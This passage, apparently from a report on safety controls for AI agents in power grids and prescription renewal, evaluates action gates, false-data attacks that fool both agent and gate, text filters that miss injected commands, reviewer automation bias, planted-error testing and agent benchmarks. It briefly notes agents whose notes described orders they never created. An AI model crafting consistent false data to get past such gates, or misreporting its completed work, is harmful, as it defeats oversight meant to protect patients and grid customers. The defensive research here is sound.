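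The test cases came from three standard networks with up to 69 nodes, and the worst case had 29 problems at once. Four of the six models resolved every case. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite resolved 63% and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. These failures happened on a copy, so they would have caused delays rather than cut off customers. But the published procedure stops after a set number of attempts and returns its latest network, even if problems remain. A utility would need a separate check on whether that result is good enough to use. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates Grid-Agent's verification as partial and GridMind's as only implicit.

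### How TwinGridShield performed

TwinGridShield is a gate that applies a proposed command to a read-only copy of the grid's current state and then uses the release rule above. It has no agent of its own. Rafy tested it on a standard network with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). The network has no suitable branch ratings, so he set each branch's limit at 135% of its normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. The possible commands were to change a generator's output, open a branch, cut demand at one of four critical nodes, or do nothing.

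A random program, not an LLM, proposed one command in each of 1,000 trials with varying demand. In the 500 trials that simulated attacks, it had an 84% chance of choosing an unsafe command and did so 421 times. In the other 500, the chance was 6%. Each proposal then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacks | Safe commands refused | Time for 95% of decisions |
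|---|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 0% | 0.31 ms |
| Command format only | 421 | 0% | 0.48 ms |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 | 0% | 0.41 ms |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0% | 0.44 ms |

The format check stopped none of the dangerous commands, because all of them were correctly formatted. The text filter missed attacks that didn't contain its marker phrases. Across all 1,000 trials, TwinGridShield rejected 461 commands: 330 would have overloaded a branch, 66 would have split the grid, and 65 would have cut off too much demand. The median decision took 0.18 milliseconds. Checks on a regional grid with thousands of nodes would take longer, but an operator needs far more time than that to read a proposal.

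The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gate's own model and limits also determined which commands counted as unsafe. The result confirms mainly that the program follows its own rules. Rafy says so and treats a second experiment as the real test. In it, the gate kept its original model while the actual grid differed from it.

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands accepted with wrong demand readings | Unsafe commands accepted with ratings set too high |
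|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 5% for demand, 5% for ratings | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| Up to 10% for demand, 10% for ratings | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 20% for demand, 20% for ratings | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand readings partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but the rating errors were all in the same direction. In the three-node grid, if the records listed the direct line at 100 MW when it could carry only 80 MW, the gate would approve the switching that puts 90 MW on that line.

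The gate did not refuse any safe commands in this experiment either, but a utility that added a safety margin would probably have to accept some wrongful refusals. If the gate treated the direct line's 80 MW limit as 64 MW, it would refuse to open the other line whenever the transfer was between 64 and 80 MW, even though the direct line could carry that much.

The experiments also left out voltage, cascading failures and sequences of commands. A real LLM might make different mistakes than a random program, though this matters less for a gate than for a text filter, because the gate checks only the command.

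### False evidence shared by the agent and the gate

A gate that reads the same data as the agent will tend to approve the agent's mistakes. If a false reading puts the transfer in the three-node grid at 75 MW instead of 90 MW, the agent and the gate will both calculate correctly from that figure and wrongly conclude that opening the line is safe.

Xia measured how much this matters using requests to export more solar power on a simulated local grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. The voltage limit was 5% above the normal level. The gate had no direct access to the simulated grid and had to rely on sensor readings, forecasts and equipment records. All 1,654 cases involved requests close to the limit, where a wrong decision was most likely.

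Utilities already have software that looks for readings inconsistent with the rest. It works poorly on local grids because they have few sensors, so utilities often have little data to check a solar installation's reports against. An attacker who controls those reports can change several together and keep them consistent. *GridAnchor* (2026) also notes that attackers can construct false data to pass these tests. In Xia's simulation, the largest change to any reported voltage was typically only about half a percent.

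| Gate | Unsafe requests approved during the attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model with standard tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| A second reading from the attacked source | 94% | 3% |
| Customers' meters, compared with the estimated voltage | 58% | 4% |
| Customers' meters in place of the estimate, plus a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

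Without the false data, the first gate would have blocked 99% of the unsafe requests. Widening the margins worked poorly because a margin large enough to stop most attacks also blocked every safe request. Requesting readings from the solar installations again achieved almost nothing because the attacker repeated the false values.

The remedy that worked best uses electricity meters at customers' premises, which the attacker does not control. The gate takes the measured voltage *y*, adds the rise Δ*v* that the model predicts, and requires

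*y* + Δ*v* ≤ *V*

where *V* is the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.050 times the normal voltage and the model predicts a rise of 0.025. The false estimate of the present voltage is 1.024, which gives 1.049, so the first gate approves. The meter reads 1.031, which gives 1.056, so the second gate refuses. The gate can also try a quarter or half of the requested change first and compare the actual rise with the predicted one.

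How the gate uses the meter readings matters as much as having them. When Xia fed the same four readings into the software that estimates the state of the whole grid, the false reports outweighed them. With both methods adjusted to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests when it used the software's estimate and 8% when it used the direct check.

A similar check would catch the false reading in the three-node grid. With the transfer misread as 75 MW, the model predicts that opening the line would move 25 MW onto the direct line. If a separate sensor shows the direct line's true flow of 60 MW, the gate adds the two and gets 85 MW. That is below the true result of 90 MW but above the 80 MW rating, so the gate blocks the action.

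Attackers can adapt to this check too. Xia let them report that the solar installations were already producing nearly all they could, which made the model predict almost no further rise. The gate then approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia closed this gap by calculating the rise from the export limits the operator had set, which attackers could not change. Attacks designed for the repaired gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% when the readings went into the state estimate. The gate was also weaker against errors in the utility's own records. When a record assigned equipment to the wrong electrical phase, the standard gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved one 12%. The meters' phase labels came from the same records, so the meters were not fully independent.

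In another experiment, two Claude models could call the improved gate as a tool. They did so in 93–100% of cases when the call was optional. Making it compulsory did not reduce the number of unsafe results, because the gate had wrongly approved nearly all of them. A compulsory gate is still useful for agents that skip the check. Under attack, a simple program that never called the gate carried out all 52 unsafe requests when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory.

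These results come from one simulated grid in steady conditions, and the 22% refusal rate applies to requests within 1% of the limit. Xia expects almost no wrong refusals further from the limit. Reading the meters takes minutes, so this check suits planned work better than emergencies. For the hypothetical grid agent, a utility could require independent readings only when the predicted result is close to a limit.

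### Outdated models and harms that no rule covers

A gate's model of the plant gets less accurate as the plant changes. Crews replace a transformer, move customers to another line or leave a switch open after a repair, and the records may take days to catch up. In one set of cases in Xia's simulation, a section of the grid was connected differently from how the records showed it. A gate without tests for bad data approved 44% of unsafe requests. With the tests it approved none, but it also refused every safe request until someone corrected the records. Refusing safe requests is better than approving unsafe ones, but operators who face a day of pointless refusals may be tempted to switch the gate off.

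Al-Refai and colleagues describe a principle from automated-vehicle standards that applies here. The designer defines the conditions under which a system may operate, and the system must detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. A grid gate could compare its prediction with the measured result after each action it releases. If it predicted 60 MW on a line and the sensor shows 72 MW, it should stop approving actions until an engineer finds the cause.

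Even with an accurate model, the check prevents only the harms that someone has written into the safe set. A rule that limits the total demand an operator may cut off treats a warehouse and a home with a ventilator alike, unless the utility has recorded the difference. The power-flow equations don't show whether a crew is working on a line. An action can also stay within every physical limit but serve a bad purpose, such as raising the output of one company's plant to increase that company's income. Rafy acknowledges that his gate cannot protect confidential data or determine whether an operator's objective is legitimate.

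Rules that check one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. If a patient asks for an early renewal three times in a month, each 90-day prescription may be within the limits, but together they give her nine months of tablets. The gate can catch this only if it counts the tablets she already has. A failure to act is harder to catch, because the gate checks only the actions an agent proposes. If the agent overlooks an urgent message, there is no action to check, so the hospital needs a separate timer that alerts staff when a request has had no response.

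### Why medicine has fewer computable limits

Electricity follows the same equations in every line, and manufacturers supply ratings for most equipment. A gate can therefore calculate the state of a grid after an action that nobody has tried. No comparable equation predicts whether 10 mg of lisinopril will make a particular patient faint, so for most drugs a medical gate has to check the order and the record it is based on rather than predict the patient's condition.

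| Question about a renewal | Can ordinary software answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is a weekly drug written as a daily one? | Yes, from the drug, schedule and diagnosis |
| Is the dose above the maximum? | Usually, though the maximum may depend on weight or kidney function |
| Is the potassium result recent and normal? | Yes, if the laboratory data are complete |
| Does she take the tablets as prescribed? | Only roughly, from how often she collects them |
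| Does the drug still do her more good than harm? | No |

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested such limits in a simulation. Six AI models recorded findings, prepared notes for cancer meetings and tracked follow-up examinations in 48 invented cases, most of which also had a version with a plausible but misleading statement in one document. With permission checks alone, 19.4% of runs contained at least one serious error, such as recording a finding on the wrong side of the body. With eleven fixed rules, the share was 16.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding a second language model as a checker lowered it to 13.2%.

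The rules did catch some dangerous errors. In one case, a scan had shown a blood clot in the lungs and nobody had told the treating team. The agent's summary listed a finding from a different examination as already communicated, which could have made readers think the team knew about the clot. A rule blocked the summary because the cited report belonged to another examination, and the agent corrected it. But the agents usually opened the misleading documents and misjudged them. A rule that checks whether a source exists and is current can't correct a misreading of it.

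About two-thirds of the blocked actions would have caused no violation. These unnecessary blocks were less disruptive than they might have been, because the software gave the agent the reason for each block and let it revise the action up to twice. Eminovic and colleagues found no detectable fall in the share of tasks completed correctly. If every block had gone to a person instead, staff would have spent most of their time reviewing harmless actions.

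Fixed rules do better when the errors are specific. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct records of agents working in a simulated health record and inserted one error into each copy. The 416 altered copies included orders for the wrong patient, doses ten times too high or too low, swapped units and missing laboratory checks. Together, LLM judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record detected 97% of the errors. This result probably overstates how well the rules work, since the checker was designed to look for many of these kinds of error.

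The experiment is more useful for showing what information a checker needs. LLM judges that received only the agent's final answer could not tell altered runs from correct ones and raised false alarms on more than half of the correct ones. When judges received the agent's tool calls and the record system's replies, false alarms fell to about 7% of correct runs. At that rate, a service with 400 correct renewals a day would still have about 28 false alarms a day. The benchmark's own grading program accepted all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had removed a required laboratory check, because the final order looked the same with or without it. A medication gate should therefore retrieve the laboratory result itself and never rely on the agent's statement that it has checked.

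Evidence from real medical equipment is even scarcer. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a program between an agent and medical devices that accepts only a fixed set of proposals and applies fixed checks to them. The tests involved no physical device, and the paper does not claim that the design is clinically safe.

A hospital can make up for some of these gaps by choosing drugs whose main dangers software can check. Lisinopril fits fairly well because potassium, kidney function and pregnancy normally appear in the record, although fainting may not. An antidepressant fits badly because, although its dose and interactions are easy to check, the most important danger may be that the patient has become suicidal, which laboratory tests can't detect.

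## Using human approval where it works

Human approval can fill some of the gaps that fixed rules leave. For example, a nurse who reads a patient's message may notice that he sounds suicidal, which no dose limit would catch. But a reviewer can correct an agent only if she has the time and information to disagree with it. In experiments, people often accepted wrong advice even when they could easily have looked up the right answer.

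### Three forms of oversight

A person can approve every action before it takes effect, approve only the exceptions, or watch the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. The choice depends on how long an action can wait and how much harm it could do before someone stopped it.

| Form | Speeds at which it is possible | Severity it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Each action can wait minutes or hours, and there are few of them | Serious or permanent harm | An operator decides on each switching proposal |
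| Approval of exceptions | The exceptions can wait, while routine actions go ahead at once | Routine actions can do only minor or correctable harm | A clinician reviews only renewals with a changed dose or an old blood test |
| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Harm develops more slowly than a person can notice and react | Harm that staff can still reverse | A clerk watches an agent move routine check-ups and can pause it |

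Monitoring is too slow to stop an action that takes effect in under a second, such as opening a breaker. A person can still control such an action by approving it beforehand, as the operator does with switching proposals.

Monitoring also fails when there are too many actions to follow. If the hypothetical renewal agent handles 40 requests an hour and the person monitoring it needs two minutes to understand each one, she can follow only 30 and falls ten further behind every hour. ASD's ACSC warns that agents can outpace human monitoring. She could still watch totals, such as the number of renewals for each drug, and pause the agent if one jumped.

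### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. It leads people to miss problems the software did not flag and to follow wrong recommendations.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both effects in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case included one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The system gave no alerts in three cases, flagged the unsafe drug in another three, and missed it but flagged a safe drug in the remaining three.

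| Alerts | Unsafe drug missed | Safe comparison drug withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students did much worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts, even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system. Interruptions and longer cases made no detectable difference. The students had little experience and were not treating real patients, so practising physicians would probably miss fewer errors. The comparison between the three conditions is more reliable because the same students worked under all of them.

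Practising physicians can also be misled by flawed AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% range 8 to 20).

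NEJM Clinician, summarising what appears to be the same trial, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training helped, only that it did not remove the problem.

Experience offers some protection against accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital that assigns its most senior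 physicians to approve renewals should expect fewer missed errors, but still many. An agent that performs well in its first weeks could build trust the same way those ten correct suggestions did.

Clinicians have made similar mistakes with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. They rejected the other three-quarters, a much better result than in the mammogram experiment.

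Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer often kept or worsened their diagnosis, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in other research. It also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify, which suggests making the evidence easier to check instead of adding explanation.

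The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a usable agent would be. The students and the Pakistani physicians in the flawed-advice group received wrong advice in a third to a half of cases. If the renewal agent gets 0.5% of requests wrong, a prescriber who reviews 100 a day will see an error about once every two days. Long runs of correct proposals could make her less attentive than the people in the trials, although she would also know her patients better and have more at stake.

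The problem is harder to measure in control rooms. Lyell and colleagues note that most research on automation bias comes from aviation and industrial process control. They also cite human-factors experiments in which some people followed a wrong recommendation after looking at all the information needed to reject it. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss a hazard that the AI has missed, but its guide gives no error rates. A utility shouldn't assume that its operators would perform like medical students. It could include unsafe proposals in simulator exercises and count how many the operators accept. CISA also recommends training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, temperature sensors and what they can see or hear.

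### Why prescribers override drug alerts

Hospitals have long used software that prompts prescribers to reconsider. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, prescribers overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings across health systems, with a median of 87%.

Overriding an alert is not necessarily a mistake. The same article describes a medical centre where prescribers received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which later proved clinically insignificant. A physician who dismissed all 48 would have been right about 44 times. The danger is that physicians stop reading the alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions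 of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* also lists poor visual design among the causes.

More specific alerts do better, but the setting matters. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 37% of the warnings overall, 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients with a record of an earlier painkiller of this type and about 4% of all other alerts, as calculated from the published counts.

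That difference is a warning for the renewal service, because every renewal concerns a drug that the patient already has. Overriding may often be reasonable when the patient has taken the drug without trouble. But the main reason to review a renewal is that something may have changed since the last one, and a prescriber has little reason to look for the change when the drug is familiar.

### When review catches errors

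The students in the prescribing experiment caught almost 92% of unsafe drugs when a correct alert pointed to them, compared with about half when they searched unaided. People seem to be much better at judging a specific concern than at staying alert for an error that could be anywhere.

Reviewers also need a process that makes a serious warning hard to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialty hospital whose software sorted its warnings into three levels. The hospital intercepted 96.9% of the 3,427 prescriptions flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% of those at the warning level and only 1% of the 52,146 that produced a reminder, so the reminders offered little protection. The strength of the warning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the levels covered different problems.

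Reducing the number of warnings can also help. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it with narrower criteria. Alerts fell by 75%, to about 12 per admission if the number of admissions stayed similar, and prescribers accepted the new system more readily.

Showing people how reliable a particular answer is may also improve their judgement. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show which one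 helped. Such a traffic light could also fail along with the agent if all the models read the same forged letter.

### The workload of 400 renewals

Reviewing all 400 daily requests at two minutes each would take 13.3 hours. The agent would still save about 20 hours a day compared with staff handling every request themselves at five minutes each. Two minutes is a modest allowance, since TechTarget cites an analysis that linked each patient message to 2.3 more minutes of record-system time a day.

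At 30 seconds per request, the review time falls to 3.3 hours a day. A prescriber could read the agent's summary in 30 seconds, but she would struggle to open the laboratory results and the patient's message too. If only 10% of requests go to a person, reviewing them at two minutes each takes 80 minutes a day and leaves the remaining 360 actions to the other safeguards.

These options can be compared by the errors they leave. Let *n* be the number of requests, *p* the share that the agent gets wrong, *s* the share of those errors that reach a reviewer, and *c* the share of them that she catches. The number of wrong renewals that get past review is

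*n* × *p* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

With *n* = 400 and *p* = 0.5%, the agent makes two errors a day. The values of *s* and *c* below are assumptions for illustration.

| Review | Staff time a day | Actions without review | *s* | *c* | Errors left a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request, two minutes | 13.3 hours | 0 | 100% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Every request, 30 seconds | 3.3 hours | 0 | 100% | 20% | 1.6 |
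| 10%, chosen by good rules | 80 minutes | 360 | 70% | 80% | 0.9 |
| 10%, chosen at random | 80 minutes | 360 | 10% | 80% | 1.8 |

If these assumptions are roughly right, reviewing well-chosen exceptions prevents nearly as many errors as careful review of everything, in a tenth of the time. The result depends heavily on the rules for choosing the exceptions. Ordinary software should apply these rules, sending a request to a person if, for example, the dose has changed, the blood test is old or the drug is especially dangerous. The agent should not choose the exceptions, because an agent that has misread a chart usually has no reason to flag its mistake.

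Exception rules will miss faults that nobody expected, so the hospital group could also have staff review 20 randomly chosen renewals a day. That would bring the total review time to two hours and give staff some chance of noticing a fault among the routine requests.

The group also needs a lawful way to issue the other 360 prescriptions, such as a physician-approved protocol or an agreement like Utah's. If the law requires a prescriber's signature on each one, a physician who signs all 360 unread takes responsibility for them without making them safer. Under the task-sorting procedure, exception-only approval suits drugs whose worst effects are mild. Other drugs need a prescriber's careful review every time, even if that means the agent handles fewer drugs.

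### What an approval screen should show

The agent's summary can't be the reviewer's only evidence, because whatever misled the agent may also have shaped the summary. Suppose a forged letter leads the renewal agent to propose 40 mg of lisinopril instead of 10 mg and to describe the request as routine. Even a careful prescriber who sees only the words "routine renewal, no changes" will approve it, and so would a second prescriber reading the same words. An accidental error can have the same effect, since a model that misreads a dose will probably repeat the error in its summary.

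The action gate, or another program outside the agent, should therefore build the screen and retrieve the evidence itself.

| What the prescriber sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Routine renewal, no changes" | The agent's summary, labelled as such |
| Lisinopril 40 mg once a day for 90 days | The exact command awaiting approval |
| Current dose 10 mg, so the new dose is four times higher | The signed prescription and a simple calculation |
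| Last potassium and kidney test two years ago | The laboratory's system |
| Staff can cancel until the patient collects the tablets | The pharmacy's order status |

The contradiction between the first two rows is now obvious. The screen should also offer the patient's message and the letter in full, and label the letter as a scanned document from an unconfirmed sender. The evidence itself might be false, so the prescriber needs to know where each item came from.

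The screen shows what will change and whether staff can undo it, because a person should spend longer on an action that is hard to reverse. For the hypothetical grid agent, it would list each breaker that would move, the line loadings from a conventional solver and the time of the latest readings. It would also show that an operator can close a breaker again but cannot undo an outage caused by opening it.

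Approval should apply only to the command shown on the screen. If the agent changes the dose or quantity afterwards, the gate should require a new approval. ASD's ACSC recommends cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which would let the gate detect such a change.

The number of requests also needs a limit. If each request takes two minutes to check, two reviewers with an hour each can handle 60. Any beyond that should wait or go to other staff, because rushing would cut a two-minute check to 30 seconds. Staff should also investigate a sudden rise in requests, since an attacker may be trying to hide a harmful request among harmless ones.

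Proposals that nobody needs add to reviewers' workload. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose AI drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that staff never answered. The 75 health professionals in the study used only 19.4% of the drafts.

The reviewer could also decide before seeing the agent's recommendation. The evidence for this is mixed. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, cite one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately this way and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse and rarely revised their first judgement. In their own experiment, 50 US pharmacists checked pictures of pills. When the software wrongly rejected a correct pill, the pharmacists lost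 slightly more trust in it if it objected only after they had decided than if it gave its opinion from the start. The paper reports trust, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which order is safer. Deciding first would probably be worth the extra time for a few dangerous drugs, but for routine renewals it would use up much of the time the agent saves.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A hospital can't tell from approval rates whether its reviewers are paying attention, because a reviewer who approves everything will have the same approval rate however many errors the agent makes. In Utah's programme, physicians agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations to renew, but that figure doesn't show how many of the agent's errors they missed.

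The hospital can find out by planting errors. Once a day, software could add a wrong renewal for an invented patient to the review queue, and the gate would block it from ever reaching a pharmacy. If the reviewer approved it, the software would tell her at once and record the miss. Airport X-ray machines similarly show screeners images of weapons that are not in the bag. Planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert, because they know some proposals are wrong.

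A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 16 of 20, their true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, but planting 100 errors at one a day takes more than three months. It therefore makes sense to combine all reviewers' results and use them to improve the screen before blaming anyone.

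The errors should vary and resemble the agent's real ones, such as a wrong dose, a missing blood test or a reassuring summary that the chart contradicts. If reviewers catch 90% of the wrong doses but only 30% of the missing tests, the hospital should have the action gate automatically block renewals with a missing test instead of relying on reviewers to notice.

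## Testing, staged release and return to manual operation

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch mistakes, but a hospital or utility also has to test how the agent, its gate and its reviewers perform together. It can test dangerous situations in a simulation, but because simulations simplify those situations, it also needs to test the agent in live use, where mistakes can affect people. It therefore makes sense to release the agent in stages and give it more access only after it has performed well with less.

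### Six stages of release

CISA advises utilities to test first on dedicated test equipment, where crude models allow quick changes, then on more realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production. ASD's ACSC advises widening an agent's access in stages and taking back access and autonomy after failures. The table lists six stages based on this advice.

| Stage | What happens | What to measure | What sends the agent back |
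|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent works on invented patients or a modelled grid, with attacks and false data | Correct results over repeated runs, and dangerous actions that pass the gate | Any dangerous action that passes the gate: fix it and start again |
| Copies of real records or equipment | The agent uses a copy of the record system, or spare controllers | Rejected orders, time-outs, and behaviour when a tool fails | A tool that works differently from the simulated one: back to simulation |
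| Silent running | The agent receives live requests, but staff do the work and never see its proposals | Disagreements with staff, and who was right | A serious error that the gate would have released: back to simulation |
| Read-only use | Staff see the agent's findings but take every action themselves | Time saved, and planted errors that staff accept | Staff make more errors with the agent than without it: back to silent running |
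| Limited write access | The agent prepares or issues a few kinds of action, up to a daily limit | Wrong actions, and the time until someone notices them | One serious wrong action, or slow detection: back to read-only use |
| Wider use | The owner adds drugs, sites or equipment one group at a time | The same figures for each group | An alarm in one group: that group returns to limited access |

The owner should write down the limits for each stage before that stage begins, because managers who have already paid for an agent will be tempted to explain away a bad result. When the agent gets a new model version, it returns to simulation, whatever stage it had reached.

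The hypothetical grid agent never gets write access to the control system. In its fifth stage, operators may carry out its proposals, at first only for planned work on a few lines.

A copy of real records is as sensitive as the original. CISA warns against exposing production data in test systems, so the hospital should remove patients' identities or protect the copy as strictly as the live records. For equipment tests, CISA suggests using virtual controllers where physical effects don't matter and real hardware later.

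Staff decisions are sometimes wrong, so a disagreement during silent running doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. If staff get 1% of 400 daily renewals wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong, errors will cause about six disagreements a day, and staff will be wrong in about four of them. A clinician who doesn't know which answer came from the agent should decide which is right. The agent also can't ask a patient a question and receive a reply during silent running, so the hospital learns nothing about how the agent handles replies.

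### Test environments for power grids

Researchers have built shared tests, called benchmarks, that an owner can use in the simulation stage. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the pairs of simultaneous failures that would overload a grid most, a task that grid planners know well. It used a standard 39-node network with 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which gives 1,035 pairs. An agent could run the exact calculation on only 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 worst. A hidden program had calculated all 1,035 and gave credit only for pairs that the agent had both calculated and reported.

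| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: try the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Script that combines three rules | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |

The best language model did much worse than a rule that an engineer could write in an afternoon. Its results varied widely across the eight operating conditions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Command-R calculated 13% of the worst pairs but usually did not file its report. None of the language models used the tool for reducing overloads, although a scripted method used it to cut the severity of overloads by about 8%.

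The test leaves out voltage, and its network is so small that an ordinary computer could easily check all 1,035 pairs. Mylonas and colleagues describe it as a pilot, not a ranking of models, and newer models may do better. Xia points out that the benchmark changes the operating conditions but never gives the agent false data. A utility that tests only with correct readings will miss one of the main dangers, because false data can lead both the agent and its gate to approve an unsafe action.

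Agents did better on other grid benchmarks. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 kinds of engineering task, and the strongest agents scored close to the maximum on its compact set. When every agent failed the same task, Trashchenkov treated this as a sign that the test might be faulty, and found a bug in the scoring program that earlier checks had missed. In *PowerBench* (2026), models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several at once. Many of these failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so better search tools alone would not have prevented them.

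A utility can also test its own configuration. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed for agents in power systems and OT that the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or a tool, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder until the agent fails. For the hypothetical grid agent, engineers could increase the number of simultaneous faults one at a time. If the agent's plans became unsafe at four faults, the utility could have it switch off automatically at three. The testbed offers a useful method, but it is not yet evidence about any model because the announcement gives no scores.

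### Test environments for health records

MedAgentBench, a Stanford benchmark, has 300 physician-written tasks, such as finding a test result or ordering a drug in a simulated health record. The best model in the original results completed 69.67% of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports 94.0% for that model and 93.7% for the strongest general model in its comparison. These figures come from the medical model's developer, but they suggest that the benchmark no longer distinguishes well between good agents.

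A score of 94% is also weaker evidence of prescribing ability than it appears. Ghafouri explains that only three of the 300 original tasks require a medication order, and that the simulated server acknowledges orders without saving them. An agent therefore never has to work with the results of its own actions. Most tasks also involve a single step.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor built from 100 real consultations between family doctors and specialists at Stanford. Tasks take 27 tool calls on average, and the server saves each order. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of its roughly seven checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of 12 models, completing 46% of tasks on a given attempt but only 28% on all three attempts.

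If every task had the same 46% chance of success, the model would have completed about 10% of them three times in a row. The actual share was almost three times as high, so the model could do some tasks reliably and nearly always failed others. A hospital could therefore give an agent only the kinds of task that it completes every time in repeated tests.

In a comparison of GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, the agents rarely reached a wrong conclusion but more often left out a detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan. When an action failed, the most common reason was that the agent had described the right order in its note but never created it. In a renewal service, this error would leave a patient waiting for tablets that nobody had prescribed. The gate could catch it by comparing the agent's closing message with the orders in the record.

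These consultations are much harder than renewing lisinopril, and another language model graded some of the checkpoints, so the 46% does not predict how many renewals an agent would get right. Results for newer models come from different tasks. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 75 tasks that involve medical images and the analysis of records, not placing orders.

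*PatientAgentBench* (2026) is closer to a renewal service because its agents talk to patients. The strongest agents passed its clinical safety criteria in 97–99% of conversations. At 400 conversations a day, that would leave 4 to 12 failures, and a hospital would have to read them to learn which, if any, were harmless.

A final score can also leave out how an agent reached its result. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) takes 342 tasks from three existing benchmarks and records the process as well as the outcome, including whether the evidence belonged to the right patient and whether the agent verified its work. The renewal agent's owner could do the same with a test set of its own past requests. Public benchmarks can rule out a weak model, but only tests with the hospital's own drugs, letters and record system will show whether a strong model works there.

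### How many trials are enough

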